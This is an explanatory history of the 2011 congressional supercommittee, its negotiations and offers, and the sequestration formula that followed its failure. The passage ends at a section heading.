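# The 2011 congressional supercommittee and the automatic cuts that failed to force a deal

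## The 2011 debt-limit crisis and the idea of forcing a deal with a penalty

The Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction, or supercommittee, was a panel of six Republicans and six Democrats from the United States Congress. Congress created it in August 2011 through the Budget Control Act and gave it until 23 November to agree on a plan to reduce federal deficits by at least $1.2 trillion over ten years. If no plan became law, automatic spending cuts would follow, and the people who designed those cuts expected both parties to hate them. The committee did not reach an agreement, and the cuts began in March 2013.

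### Deficits, debt and the debt limit

A government runs a deficit when it spends more than it collects in a year, and it borrows to cover the gap. Its debt is the total of that borrowing still unpaid. American law caps what the Treasury may borrow, and only Congress can raise this cap, called the debt limit. Raising it does not authorize new spending. By the time the Treasury nears the limit, Congress has already passed the tax and spending laws that make the borrowing necessary. If Congress refuses to raise the limit, the Treasury cannot pay all its bills and could soon default on the government's bonds. Congress had always eventually acted, and by the Treasury count in *Taming the National Debt*, it had raised, extended or redefined the limit 78 times since 1960.

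Congress sets discretionary spending each year in appropriation laws. This spending includes most of the defense budget and much of the money for education and scientific research. Mandatory spending, which the Budget Control Act calls direct spending, continues under standing law without a yearly vote. It pays for Social Security pensions, Medicare (health insurance for the elderly and disabled) and Medicaid (health coverage for the poor). In 2011 the parties could agree fairly easily to cap total discretionary spending, because a cap leaves later Congresses to decide which programs shrink. They could not agree on mandatory programs or taxes.

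### The standoff

Republicans had won the House of Representatives in November 2010. Democrats still held the Senate and the presidency, under Barack Obama, so nothing could become law without support from both parties. Eighty-seven of the House Republicans were newcomers. Many of them felt more loyal to activists in the Tea Party, a conservative movement against federal spending and taxes, than to their own leaders, according to *How Washington took the US to the brink and back* (2011), a Reuters reconstruction published by the Mail & Guardian. In April the new majority had come close to a government shutdown before securing $38 billion in cuts. Fifty-nine House Republicans voted against that deal because they thought the cuts were too small.

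The debt limit gave Republicans much more leverage. The Treasury reached the $14.294 trillion limit on 16 May and could use accounting measures to keep paying its bills only until 2 August. Early in May, John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, had demanded spending cuts larger than whatever new borrowing Congress allowed. Reynolds and Wallach, in a Brookings Institution timeline of these fights, call this the "Boehner Rule". Most of his party would not accept any tax increase.

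Obama had set out his own terms on 13 April in a White House document, *The President's Framework for Shared Prosperity and Shared Fiscal Responsibility*. He proposed $4 trillion of deficit reduction over twelve years, with three dollars of spending cuts and interest savings for every dollar from tax reform. He also opposed extending George W. Bush's tax cuts for the highest earners. He wanted a debt-limit increase big enough to last until after the November 2012 election.

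Vice President Joe Biden led a first set of talks, which identified about $1 trillion in possible spending cuts. Democrats would accept even those only with some new revenue, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group. At the end of June Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, walked out over taxes. Meanwhile, Obama and Boehner were privately negotiating a "grand bargain" of roughly $4 trillion over ten years, and they came close. A Republican aide said that the White House had accepted his side's figure of nearly $800 billion in added revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the Obama-Boehner debt talks collapsed* (2011). Boehner withdrew on 22 July. He thought the White House had changed its terms at the last minute, while White House officials thought he could not overcome the rebels in his own party.

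Congressional leaders then sketched a two-step deal. According to a commentary from the Hoover Institution, the debt limit would rise immediately by about $900 billion to $1 trillion, in exchange for slightly more than that in spending cuts. It would rise again the following year, once a joint committee had acted on further savings. Obama refused. The second step would have brought the country back to the edge of default within months.

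House Republicans passed a two-step bill on 29 July by 218 votes to 210, but the Senate defeated it two hours later. The next day the House voted down the Senate Democrats' rival bill. Biden and Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, did most of the remaining bargaining by telephone, and Obama and Boehner closed the deal on the evening of Sunday 31 July. The House approved it by 269 to 161 and the Senate by 74 to 26. Obama signed it on 2 August, the day the Treasury had expected to start running out of cash.

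The Budget Control Act kept the two steps. The first, which took effect at once, capped discretionary spending for ten years. Congress's forecasters expected the caps to save $917 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011*. The second step sent whatever the parties had failed to settle to the supercommittee, whose bill would get a guaranteed vote in both chambers. Congress told the committee to look for $1.5 trillion in savings, though a law saving $1.2 trillion would be enough to stop the automatic cuts. The debt limit could rise by at least $2.1 trillion whether or not the committee succeeded, so the threat of default that had driven the summer's bargaining would be gone by the time the committee began work. Congress therefore needed another way to press the committee to reach a deal.

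### Who proposed the automatic cuts

Automatic penalties, known in Washington as "triggers", had been under discussion for months. Obama's April plan included one that he called a debt failsafe. Across-the-board cuts would begin if, by 2014, forecasts did not show the debt falling as a share of the economy later in the decade. The cuts would have applied to ordinary programs and to "spending through the tax code", meaning deductions and other tax breaks, so part of the penalty would in effect have been a tax increase. Obama wanted to exempt Social Security, programs for the poor and Medicare benefits, and to hold back the cuts if they would worsen a recession or interfere with the response to a national security emergency. The opening statement at a Senate Finance Committee hearing on budget enforcement, held before the debt limit was raised, also suggested a mechanism that might cut spending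 or raise revenue.

The grand bargain also failed partly because of a dispute over triggers. Obama and Boehner could not agree on the ones meant to make Congress pass tax reform and benefit cuts by early 2012, according to MPR News' *Debt talks crisis* (2011). The Los Angeles Times described one version in which the Bush tax cuts for the wealthy would have lapsed if Congress failed to act on tax reform.

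The version of the penalty that became law dates from the last week of July, and by the time the cuts came due neither party would take responsibility for it. The journalist Bob Woodward, who wrote about the negotiations in *The Price of Politics* (2012), traced it to the White House. In a column carried by the Bangor Daily News (2013), he called the cuts the "brainchild" of Jack Lew, then Obama's budget director, and Rob Nabors, who handled relations with Congress. Woodward wrote that the two men, with Obama's approval, took the plan to Harry Reid, the Democratic leader of the Senate, at 2:30 p.m. on 27 July. He cited interviews with two senior aides who had been directly involved. According to a passage of his book that Senator Jeff Sessions read into the Congressional Record for 27 February 2013 (under the heading *Congratulating Senator Kaine*), Lew, Nabors and two colleagues had settled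 on language from the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit law of 1985. Lew knew that law well. The Wilson Center's *Rubber-Band Politics' Snapback Sting* notes that he had been an aide to the Speaker of the House when Congress wrote it.

Lew gave a different account while campaigning for Obama, saying that the automatic trigger came from Republican insistence. Under questioning at his confirmation hearing for Treasury secretary, recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *Nomination of Jacob J. Lew* (2013), he conceded that "we went back to" the Gramm-Rudman plan, but said that the administration had not been pushing for an enforcement mechanism at that moment. In *Five Myths About the Sequester*, the political scientists Mann and Ornstein write that Republicans insisted on a trigger and Lew supplied the specifics. They think Woodward is right only "in a narrow sense", because he starts his account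 in the middle of the negotiations.

These accounts are more compatible than the people who gave them admitted. All of them come from the later quarrel over blame, and Sessions was reading Woodward aloud to sink Lew's nomination. Reporting from the summer of 2011 is more useful, because nobody yet had much reason to disown the cuts. In the Reuters account, Obama telephoned Boehner on 23 July to say that he would veto a deal that depended on a second debt-limit vote, and suggested that they find another way to make sure Congress followed through. So the Republicans wanted a guarantee of the second round of savings, Obama refused to use the debt limit for it, and his aides came up with a substitute. Lew's remark about what the administration was not pushing for is hard to reconcile with that call, and harder to reconcile with the failsafe that Obama had been proposing since April. But Woodward's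 word "brainchild" fits the formula, which Obama's aides devised, better than it fits the Republicans' demand for a guarantee.

### What the cuts would hit, and what they would spare

Negotiators dropped tax increases from the penalty early. Mann and Ornstein write that Lew's proposal included automatic tax increases and that Republicans rejected them. Lew gave the senators a similar account. He said the White House would have preferred a penalty that affected both taxes and spending, but Republicans found taxes unacceptable, and sequestration (the formal name for the automatic cuts) was the only alternative anyone could think of that both sides might accept.

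The White House was somewhat reassured that the Bush tax cuts were due to expire on 1 January 2013, just as the automatic cuts would begin. Its fact sheet on the agreement, *Bipartisan Debt Deal*, called that expiry the "forcing event already in law" and estimated that Obama could gain nearly $1 trillion by vetoing an extension for high earners. On this view, Republicans did face a tax penalty, but under a different law from the one that set the automatic cuts.

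With taxes out of the formula, the Democrats wanted automatic cuts to the military, which became the last sticking point of the final weekend. Biden and McConnell spoke nine times in two days about the trigger's design and the size of the defense cuts. McConnell offered to extend the cuts to everything related to security, including the State Department and veterans' care. Defense took half the cuts, although it made up only about 20 percent of the budget, as the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Summary of the Budget Control Act of 2011* (2011) noted. Press reports at the time, which the Congressional Research Service summarized, described the pairing of defense with domestic programs as a way to push lawmakers toward an agreement. According to Woodward's book, Obama's adviser David Plouffe could hardly believe that the Republicans would accept this arrangement.

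The Democrats also had programs to protect. The automatic cuts exempted Social Security, Medicaid and most programs for the poor, and any cut to Medicare would be small and fall on doctors and hospitals. When McConnell's aides pushed to include Medicaid during a late conference call, Lew shouted "No, no, no!", according to a Politico report that Sessions also read to the Senate.

Each party had therefore removed from the penalty what it most wanted to protect. Three months earlier, the Peterson-Pew Commission on Budget Reform, a panel of former legislators and budget officials, had instead urged in *Peterson-Pew Fiscal Targets* (2011) that a trigger cover both revenue and spending on the broadest possible base, because pain that reached nearly all voters and interests would do the most to spur action. Obama, too, opposed defense cuts as large as those that remained in the penalty, as his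 press secretary, Jay Carney, told reporters in the White House's *Press Briefing* (2011) of 1 August. The penalty was therefore less neatly divided between the parties than "half defense, half domestic" suggests.

### How a forcing penalty is supposed to work

Carney explained the reasoning at the same briefing: "the whole point of the trigger is that nobody wants to do them." The designers wanted cuts bad enough that Congress would pass something else to avoid them.

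The Peterson-Pew Commission had distinguished between forcing and enforcing penalties. Legislators set a forcing penalty in advance to push themselves into an agreement they have not yet made, and an enforcing penalty to make themselves keep one they already have. The Budget Control Act used sequestration for both purposes. If a later Congress spent more than the caps allowed, across-the-board cuts would cancel the excess. This was an enforcing penalty, because the parties had already agreed on the caps. The $1.2 trillion in automatic cuts was a forcing penalty, because there was no agreement behind it, only a committee instructed to find one. Forcing is harder than enforcing because the penalty has to make legislators accept a bargain they have so far turned down, rather than keep one they once preferred to having none.

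A small example, with illustrative numbers that are not estimates for 2011, shows how a penalty might force a deal. Suppose each party rates the status quo at 0 and the best available deal at −4. The deal may be good for the country, but it includes tax increases that one party's voters resent and benefit cuts that the other's resent, while the harm from the debt comes later and falls on everybody. Neither party signs, because both prefer the status quo. Now add a penalty that each party rates at −10 and that will follow if they fail to agree. If both are sure it will happen, both sign because they prefer the deal to the penalty, and the penalty never takes effect.

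The parties usually can't be sure the cuts will happen, because Congress can repeal what it has enacted, so each has to guess the probability, *p*. Refusing then has an expected value of −10 × *p*, and the deal, with its loss of 4, is better only if *p* is above 40 percent. In general, the probability has to exceed the loss from the deal divided by the loss from the penalty. Both parties have to believe it does, because either can block the deal by refusing. If one puts the chance at 60 percent, it expects to lose 6 by refusing and would rather sign, but if the other puts it at 30 percent, it expects to lose only 3 and holds out.

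The threat of default had pressured the parties in the same way all summer. Many rank-and-file Republicans thought the government could get through a default, but Reuters found that the party's leaders never doubted the Treasury's warnings of catastrophe, and they made a deal in time. The White House fact sheet presented the automatic cuts as a way to keep up that kind of pressure without risking the country's credit again.

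The penalty did not work, and each of the three main explanations changes a different number in the example. The first is that the penalty was too mild, too late and too easy to cancel, so the loss was smaller than 10 or its probability was below 40 percent. The second is that the parties were too far apart for any penalty to work. If the best deal means a loss of 12 for one party, that party will not sign even to avoid a certain loss of 10. The third is that failure suited both parties, because each earned credit with its own voters by refusing to give ground. Even a reward worth 3 would raise the probability needed from 40 percent to 70 percent.

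## The committee, its guaranteed vote and its talks

Congress threatened automatic cuts if the supercommittee failed, but it also guaranteed that any bill the committee agreed on would get a quick vote that a minority could not block by the usual means. Title IV of the *Budget Control Act of 2011* set out who would choose the members, how they would vote, and how their bill would move through both chambers.

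### The members and their rules

Four party leaders each had fourteen days to appoint three members from their own chamber. The Act did not mention party. The committee split evenly because two of the leaders were Democrats and two were Republicans, and all four chose from their own side. Thurber (2012), in *Agony, Angst, and the Failure of the Supercommittee*, lists the twelve:

| Leader | Members |
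|---|---|
| Harry Reid, Senate majority leader (Democrat) | Patty Murray (co-chair), Max Baucus, John Kerry |
| Mitch McConnell, Senate minority leader (Republican) | Jon Kyl, Rob Portman, Pat Toomey |
| John Boehner, Speaker of the House (Republican) | Jeb Hensarling (co-chair), Fred Upton, Dave Camp |
| Nancy Pelosi, House minority leader (Democrat) | Xavier Becerra, Jim Clyburn, Chris Van Hollen |

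Several members already had considerable power over the laws they would have to change. Baucus and Camp chaired the Senate and House committees that write tax law. Kyl was the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, and Portman had once run the White House budget office. Murray headed the Democrats' campaign committee for Senate elections. Baucus, Camp, Becerra and Hensarling had all served on Obama's 2010 fiscal commission, known as Bowles-Simpson after its co-chairs, and all four had voted against its plan.

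The committee could propose any mix of taxes and spending cuts. A plan needed the votes of a majority, seven of the twelve members, and nobody could vote by proxy. Neither co-chair had a casting vote. Members also had to receive an estimate of the plan's effects from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan forecasters, at least 48 hours before they voted.

The timetable ran from September to January, and only some of its dates carried a consequence:

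| Deadline | Step | Result of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2011 | Committee holds its first meeting | None stated |
| 14 October | Other congressional committees may send suggestions | None; the step was optional |
| 23 November | Committee votes on its report and bill | The bill loses its guaranteed vote |
| 2 December | Committee sends an approved bill to the president and congressional leaders | None stated |
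| 9 December | Standing committees return the bill unchanged | Senate: the bill goes forward anyway. House: any member may move to take it from the committee |
| 23 December | Both chambers pass the bill | The bill loses its guaranteed vote |
| 15 January 2012 | The bill becomes law | Automatic cuts follow in January 2013 |

### The route through Congress

If seven members had approved a plan, the majority leaders of the House and Senate would have had to introduce it as identical bills. The standing committees, which normally write tax and spending law, could have recommended for or against the bill but not altered it. In the House, the bill would have received two hours of debate and a vote. The minority party would not have had the motion to recommit, its usual last chance to propose a change.

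The Senate provisions mattered more because a Senate minority can normally block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 of the 100 senators. According to the Congressional Research Service, a major bill may need one such vote on taking it up, another on an important amendment, and another on the bill itself. The Act removed these obstacles. Senators could not debate the motion to take up the bill. A simple majority could pass that motion, and if it failed, a senator could offer it again. Debate on the bill would last at most 30 hours, with no amendments, and a simple majority could then pass it.

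These rules also weakened the party leaders, because a bipartisan majority could bring the bill to the floor even if the Speaker or the Senate majority leader opposed a vote. A plan that most House Democrats and a minority of Republicans supported might therefore have passed, although a Speaker would ordinarily be reluctant to allow a vote on it.

### What the guarantee did not cover

The Act guaranteed a vote only on a plan that the committee had approved. A 6–6 split would leave no committee bill to vote on, and the guarantee did not cover a co-chair's draft or a rival plan from other members of Congress.

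Congress had removed the power of 41 senators to block a bill under ordinary Senate rules, but six of the supercommittee's twelve members could still block a plan. Approval took seven votes, or 58 percent, close to the Senate's 60. The committee's threshold was easier to meet in one way, because a single defector from either party would have been enough. But a plan backed by six Democrats and one Republican would still have had to pass a Republican House, and one backed by six Republicans and one Democrat would have had to pass a Democratic Senate. The Congressional Research Service thought the need to pass both chambers was perhaps the greatest indirect restriction on what the committee could propose.

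Under section 402(g), the bill would lose its protection if the committee did not vote by 23 November or if both chambers did not pass it by 23 December. Because of the 48-hour rule, the members needed a finished plan, with CBO's estimate attached, by Monday 21 November. CBO needed time to produce that estimate. On Friday 18 November, Van Hollen told Bloomberg that most of any agreement had to reach CBO that night, according to CBS News' *Supercommittee Dems rebuff GOP contingency plan*.

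Even an approved plan could have failed in other ways. The guarantee stopped committees, leaders and filibustering minorities from keeping the bill off the floor, but a majority in either chamber could still refuse to take it up, and in the House one refusal would have been final. The president could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Section 404 acknowledged that either chamber could change the rules at any time without the other's consent. The danger from this was limited, because the bill would have lost its protection in the Senate if the House had used this power to amend it. Congress ended up testing only one of these limits, the committee's own voting rule.

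### Seven weeks without an offer

The committee first met on 8 September. Murray and Hensarling spent much of the next three weeks settling how often and where to meet and who would hold the gavel (they took turns), according to *Super committee had glimpse of elusive compromise* (2011), a reconstruction from interviews with aides. Relations were friendly; members bought one another lunch, and Kerry and Portman went cycling together.

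The first offer to reach the press came on 25 October, nearly seven weeks into the eleven between that meeting and the deadline. The full committee had almost stopped meeting by then. It last met in private on 26 October and in public on 1 November, according to the Politico journalist Mike Allen, quoted in Political Wire's *Why the Supercommittee Failed* (2011). Allen concluded that there had never been a functioning supercommittee. Thurber, however, counts dozens of private meetings, some of the whole committee and some of smaller groups. Both accounts can be right if most of the late bargaining took place in small groups, which the aides' account of November supports.

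### The offers

The figures for these offers come largely from leaks. Two Washington groups made many of them comparable: the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), which thought the Democrats had already conceded a great deal, and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which wanted the largest deal possible. The table uses their figures where they exist and press reports elsewhere. All amounts cover ten years and exclude savings Congress had already enacted in 2011.

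| Date | Offer | Total savings | New revenue | Health-program cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 October | Democrats | $2.55 trillion, after $450 billion for a jobs bill | $1.3 trillion | $475 billion |
| 27 October | Republicans | $1.95 trillion ($2.2 trillion in press reports) | $40 billion ($640 billion by Republicans' count) | $685 billion |
| 7 November | Democrats | $2.3 trillion, before any stimulus | $1 trillion | $400 billion |
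| 7 November | Republicans (Toomey) | $1.35 trillion (about $1.5 trillion with growth effects) | $250–300 billion (up to $500 billion by Toomey's count) | $275 billion or $375 billion |
| 11 November | Democrats (Murray) | $1.5 trillion | $400 billion (at least $800 billion by Republicans' count) | $275 billion |
| 18 November | Republicans (fallback) | $643 billion | $3 billion ($229 billion by Republicans' count) | None |
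| 21 November | Democrats (Kerry) | Not reported | "Several hundred billion" dollars | Not reported |

The revenue column depends on the baseline, which is the forecast of what the government would collect if Congress did not adopt the plan. Both sides mostly used a baseline that assumed Congress would extend all the Bush tax cuts. CBPP also measured the October offers against a baseline in which the tax cuts for high earners expired. The Democrats' $1.3 trillion then fell to $434 billion, and the Republicans' $40 billion became a loss of $826 billion. Switching baselines lowers each figure by $866 billion, and much of the later quarrel over who had offered what stems from that difference.

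### The October offers

Spak (2011) reported in *Super Committee Dems Propose $3T Debt Deal* that the Democrats presented their plan in a closed meeting on 25 October. Aides said it included $200 billion to $300 billion in stimulus spending. CRFB assumed it included all of Obama's $450 billion jobs bill, which is one reason published totals for the plan range from about $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion.

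The Democrats had conceded a lot compared with earlier bipartisan plans. According to CBPP's *Democrats Offer Significant Concessions*, their plan would have cut Medicare and Medicaid by $73 billion more than Bowles-Simpson and raised at least $800 billion less in revenue. Republicans rejected it. Democratic sources told reporters that the offer was negotiable and that they hoped for a serious reply, as ABC News reported in *Details of Dem Proposal Leak Out of Super Committee* (2011).

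The Republicans replied with a $2.2 trillion package that contained no tax increases, according to PBS NewsHour's *Despite Rhetorical Gridlock, House Leaders Claim to Want a Deficit Deal* (2011), but they counted $640 billion of it as revenue. CRFB's *Competing Outlines Emerge from the Super Committee* attributes $440 billion of this to government fees, possibly including higher health premiums, and $200 billion to the extra tax Republicans expected from faster economic growth. Federal accounting treats such fees and premiums as spending reductions, and official estimates leave out the growth effects. What remained was $40 billion from a slower inflation adjustment in the tax code, according to CBPP's *Republican Plan Contains Minuscule Revenue Increase Alongside Deep Cuts*. CRFB also found no ordinary tax increase in the plan, so the $40 billion figure is the better guide to what Republicans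 had conceded.

At the 1 November hearing, Erskine Bowles outlined a compromise with $2.6 trillion in new savings, including $800 billion in revenue and about $600 billion from health programs, according to CRFB's *Bowles Plan Offers Path to Compromise*. His spending proposals were roughly midway between the two parties' positions, and his revenue figure was the one Boehner had discussed with Obama in July.

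Neither side moved toward a package of that size, and both made smaller offers next. The Democrats proposed less revenue and smaller health cuts, while the Republicans added some revenue but dropped a much larger amount of spending cuts. CRFB's *Let's Add on Instead of Claw-Back* criticized both parties, arguing that each should have offered more of what the other wanted. By CRFB's figures, the parties were still $750 billion apart on revenue.

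### The Toomey plan

The talks came closest to succeeding on the evening of Monday 7 November, when Democrats Kerry, Baucus and Van Hollen met Republicans Toomey, Portman, Upton and Camp for nearly three hours in Baucus's private office at the Capitol. In the aides' account, the Democrats opened by proposing $1 trillion in tax increases, $1 trillion in spending cuts and $300 billion in stimulus. One Republican thumped the table, and Toomey then offered a plan, the first from a Republican on the committee to include a conventional tax increase. The Washington Times (2011) reported the opposite order, with the Democrats countering a Republican offer. The aides' version is more detailed and comes from people on both sides, but each party had a reason to present its own plan as a response to the other's.

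The Democratic plan's cuts to Medicare and other benefit programs would take effect only if Congress overhauled the tax code or if a trigger in the plan was activated, according to a document described by Treasury & Risk (2011). Half the committee's members were therefore proposing a new automatic penalty to deal with the part they could not settle, although the committee had been set up to avoid one.

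Toomey wanted to cut every income tax rate by a fifth, lowering the top rate from 35 percent to 28 percent. He would pay for this by limiting deductions and other tax breaks, and would use some of the money to reduce the deficit. The committee's six Republicans regarded this as a large concession because they had all signed a pledge against tax increases. The second-ranking Senate Democrat, Dick Durbin, called their willingness to discuss revenue a breakthrough.

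Published estimates of the plan's revenue vary widely, mostly because they count different parts of it. Individual tax reform would raise $250 billion. A slower inflation adjustment for tax brackets would add $40 billion, according to MPR News' *Deficit committee members encouraged by recent talks* (2011). Together, these two items explain why many reports put the total at about $300 billion. MPR News also lists $60 billion from corporate tax reform. CRFB separately counted about $110 billion more as growth effects, and CBPP found another $100 billion in unspecified fees and premiums. Without the corporate item, which may overlap with the growth effects, these parts total $500 billion. Toomey gave the same total in The Weekly Standard's *Toomey*, though he described it as half taxes and half other income, such as the sale of government land.

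The unspecified fees may also explain why CRFB's *Democrats and Republicans Making Efforts Toward a Deal* gives two figures for health cuts, $375 billion in one table and $275 billion in another. The figures for other mandatory programs differ by the same $100 billion in the opposite direction, so CRFB had probably moved one item from one heading to the other.

The Democrats thought the plan raised too little revenue, but Kerry tried to build on it. He suggested charging wealthier people more for Medicare, and the group discussed higher premiums and selling federal leases. A Republican aide recalled "real optimism" as the members left.

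Democrats accused Toomey's staff of leaking the plan to the Washington Post the next day, before they had had time to consider it. They also concluded, from an analysis by Congress's tax specialists at the Joint Committee on Taxation, that the plan would give multimillionaires their largest percentage tax cut since the 1920s. Van Hollen complained to reporters that Republicans wanted to make the Bush rates permanent and add almost $4 trillion to the deficit (Roll Call, 2011). Toomey, however, told The Weekly Standard that several Democrats had been very interested for about 24 hours, until colleagues on the left of their party talked them out of it. He said he had been willing to take the whole $250 billion from the top two tax brackets.

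Toomey's plan could look like a tax increase to Republicans and a tax cut to Democrats, again because of the choice of baseline. It offered at least $250 billion in new revenue compared with extending all the Bush tax cuts. If the tax cuts for high earners were instead assumed to expire, the plan would lose roughly $600 billion, based on the conversion CBPP used for the October offers. Obama opposed extending those tax cuts, so the Democrats had good reason to use the second baseline.

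### The offer Republicans said they had not received

On Friday 11 November Murray walked to Hensarling's office and, according to the aides' reconstruction, told him that Democrats would accept the framework of Toomey's plan but wanted to negotiate how to reach its total. According to CBPP's *Latest Democratic Offer Includes Further Compromise, Matches Overall Numbers of Toomey Proposal*, the Democratic offer and Toomey's plan would each save about $1.5 trillion and cut programs by $875 billion, including $275 billion from Medicare and Medicaid. Both also counted $400 billion in revenue, although a quarter of Toomey's figure came from expected growth.

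Murray had made the offer privately, so hardly anyone outside the committee knew of it, and Republicans kept complaining that the Democrats had not answered Toomey. Democratic staff leaked the details on 16 November. According to The Fiscal Times' *Super Committee* (2011), Republicans called the offer a ruse that contained at least $800 billion in new taxes. In an Associated Press story carried by WBUR (2011), Boehner's spokesman described the $400 billion as "additional" tax increases and objected to more than $300 billion in stimulus.

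The Republican figure probably includes the expiry of the Bush tax cuts for high earners, which CRFB valued at more than $800 billion. Murray's offer neither extended nor ended those cuts, and CBPP treated this as leaving the question for later. To a Republican, it meant letting taxes rise on schedule and then raising them by another $400 billion. Toomey and Hensarling may have counted the same way when they claimed that Democrats never came down from $1 trillion. Hensarling's version appeared in a Wall Street Journal article, which the forum user rc8222 (2011) reposted in *Democrats*. Unless it counts the expiring tax cuts or something similar, his claim is hard to reconcile with the offer Murray had brought to his own office.

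The two sides also disagreed about how to change Medicare, even though their health figures matched. Toomey wanted to raise the eligibility age from 65 to 67, which Murray's offer did not do. Republicans complained less about the size of the Democrats' health cuts than about their refusal to change how the programs worked. By mid-November the two sides had nearly agreed on the totals but not on tax rates or the structure of Medicare, so the close totals are weak evidence that a deal was near.

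Another opening may have come on the evening of Sunday 13 November, when four Democrats met in Murray's office to discuss a possible proposal from Camp, Upton and Portman that went further than Toomey's. Democratic aides said Republicans backed away from serious revenue the next day, but no Republican account of the episode has surfaced. The Washington Times (2011) reported that by Thursday the parties could not agree on whose turn it was to make an offer.

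### The small package and the last weekend

On Friday 18 November, David Krone, Reid's chief of staff, and Barry Jackson, an aide to Boehner, took over the bargaining. According to Newsday, Reid and Murray had approved the talks, but Pelosi and Van Hollen were annoyed to find out about them. Moments after Krone rejected one of Jackson's tax proposals, somebody leaked the details, and the talks broke down.

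The Republicans' fallback would have saved $643 billion and left Medicare, Medicaid and Social Security alone. Under the Act, if Congress had enacted a smaller committee bill, the automatic cuts would have made up only the difference, so this package would have removed about half of them. A Democratic aide called the proposal "laughable and disappointing," and the parties disagreed about what was in it. Reuters (2011) reported that Boehner's aides counted $229 billion in new revenue and fees, while Democrats counted only $3 billion, from closing a tax break for corporate jets. CBPP agreed with the Democrats and put the rest at roughly $542 billion in spending cuts and nearly $100 billion in lower interest payments. Most of the gap probably came from the same disagreement over fees that the parties had in October.

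The Star Tribune's *Debt deal?* reports that on Sunday 20 November half of the committee's members appeared on television to blame the other party, and no formal negotiations took place. But Kerry and Portman had been discussing a Democratic tax plan for most of the previous four days. A chance meeting between Kerry and Kyl at the television interviews led to a final session in Kerry's office on Monday.

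Kerry proposed several hundred billion dollars in new revenue and wanted to leave the details, including the top tax rates, to the two tax-writing committees. A Republican aide dismissed this as a repeat of earlier offers with accounting gimmicks, and doubted that Kerry's own side supported it. A Democratic aide insisted that it did. Roll Call's *Super Committee Throws In the Towel* (2011) reports both accounts and lists seven members at the meeting. The Fiscal Times' *Super Committee* mentions only Kerry, Van Hollen, Kyl and Portman.

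Minutes after the stock markets closed that Monday, Murray and Hensarling issued a joint statement. Democrats had wanted the co-chairs to appear together in public, but they could not arrange it. The co-chairs wrote that they could not make a bipartisan agreement "available to the public" in time. The odd phrasing fits the 48-hour rule, because without a finished plan and CBO estimate by Monday, the committee could not lawfully vote on Wednesday. They also said they were "deeply disappointed" and hoped that Congress could build on their work, while Reid and McConnell each issued a statement blaming the other party, according to PBS NewsHour's *Deficit 'Supercommittee' Throws in the Towel* (2011).

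The committee did not vote on a plan by the 23 November deadline, so neither chamber ever used the fast-track rules. It formally existed until 31 January 2012 but could no longer send Congress a bill protected by those rules.

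## The automatic cuts: how much, on what and when

The supercommittee's failure triggered automatic cuts, which section 302 of the Budget Control Act set to begin on 2 January 2013, almost a year after the 15 January 2012 deadline for a supercommittee bill to become law. The Senate Budget Committee's *Informed Budgeteer* (2011), a bulletin published eight days before the supercommittee's own deadline, noted that Congress and the president would have a year to decide whether to let the cuts happen or change the law.

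The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, would calculate the cuts, and the president would order them. Neither had much discretion. In a September 2012 report to Congress, OMB wrote that, except for military personnel, it could not choose which programs to exempt or what percentage to cut from the rest.

### The formula

The calculation starts from the $1.2 trillion that the committee should have saved and ends with a yearly cut for each half of the budget:

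| Step | Calculation | Result (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract whatever a committee bill has saved | 1,200 − 0 | $1,200 |
| Subtract 18 percent for interest | 1,200 − 216 | $984 |
| Divide by the nine years from 2013 to 2021 | 984 ÷ 9 | $109.3 a year |
| Split evenly between defense and everything else | 109.3 ÷ 2 | $54.7 a year each |

The 18 percent represents the interest the government would save by spending less and therefore borrowing less. Congress fixed that share in advance instead of waiting to see the actual savings. Congress also fixed the total. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the total would stay the same if later deficits were larger or smaller than expected, whereas the failsafe Obama proposed in April 2011 would have depended on debt forecasts.

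The defense half of the cuts applied only to national defense, which covers the Pentagon and a few related activities such as nuclear weapons work. The Act's original spending caps for 2012 and 2013 had put the Pentagon in a broader "security" category with homeland security, veterans' affairs and foreign affairs, but Section 302 replaced it with a category for national defense alone. Congress therefore could not meet the defense half by cutting embassies or border security. The law did not include McConnell's offer to spread the cuts over everything related to security.

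### Dividing each half

Within each half, OMB had to divide the cut between discretionary and mandatory spending in proportion to how much of each was open to cuts. Almost all defense spending is discretionary. The discretionary cap for defense was $546 billion, compared with $0.7 billion of mandatory spending, so 99.88 percent of the defense cut fell on discretionary spending.

Medicare complicated the other half. An even cut would have taken about 5 percent from all the nondefense spending within reach, by the Senate Budget Committee's arithmetic, but the Act allowed no more than 2 percent to come off most Medicare payments. OMB took that 2 percent first, which yielded $11.1 billion, and then had to find the remaining $43.6 billion elsewhere. It assigned 87 percent of the remainder to discretionary programs and 13 percent to other mandatory ones. The results for 2013, as OMB calculated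 them in September 2012, were:

| Type of spending | Open to cuts (billions) | Cut (billions) | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense, discretionary | $580.1 | $54.6 | 9.4 |
| Defense, mandatory | $0.7 | $0.07 | 10.0 |
| Medicare payments under the 2 percent limit | $554.3 | $11.1 | 2.0 |
| Other programs, discretionary | $463.5 | $38.0 | 8.2 |
| Other programs, mandatory | $73.3 | $5.6 | 7.6 for most |

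A year earlier, CBO's *Estimated Impact of Automatic Budget Enforcement Procedures* (2011) had put the discretionary cuts at 10.0 percent for defense and 7.8 percent for other programs. The dollar amounts were nearly the same as OMB's, but CBO calculated the percentages from the spending caps, while OMB used the money it expected agencies to have. OMB's total for defense included war funding and unspent money from earlier years, so it was larger than the cap even after Obama exempted military personnel. Its total for other programs was smaller than their cap, mainly because veterans' programs were exempt.

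These percentages were out of date when the cuts began, because Congress had postponed the start to 1 March 2013 and reduced the first year's total by $24 billion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in its opinion *March 1 Joint Committee Sequestration for Fiscal Year 2013* (2013) that OMB had applied the amended formula correctly.

### One year of uniform cuts, then eight of lower caps

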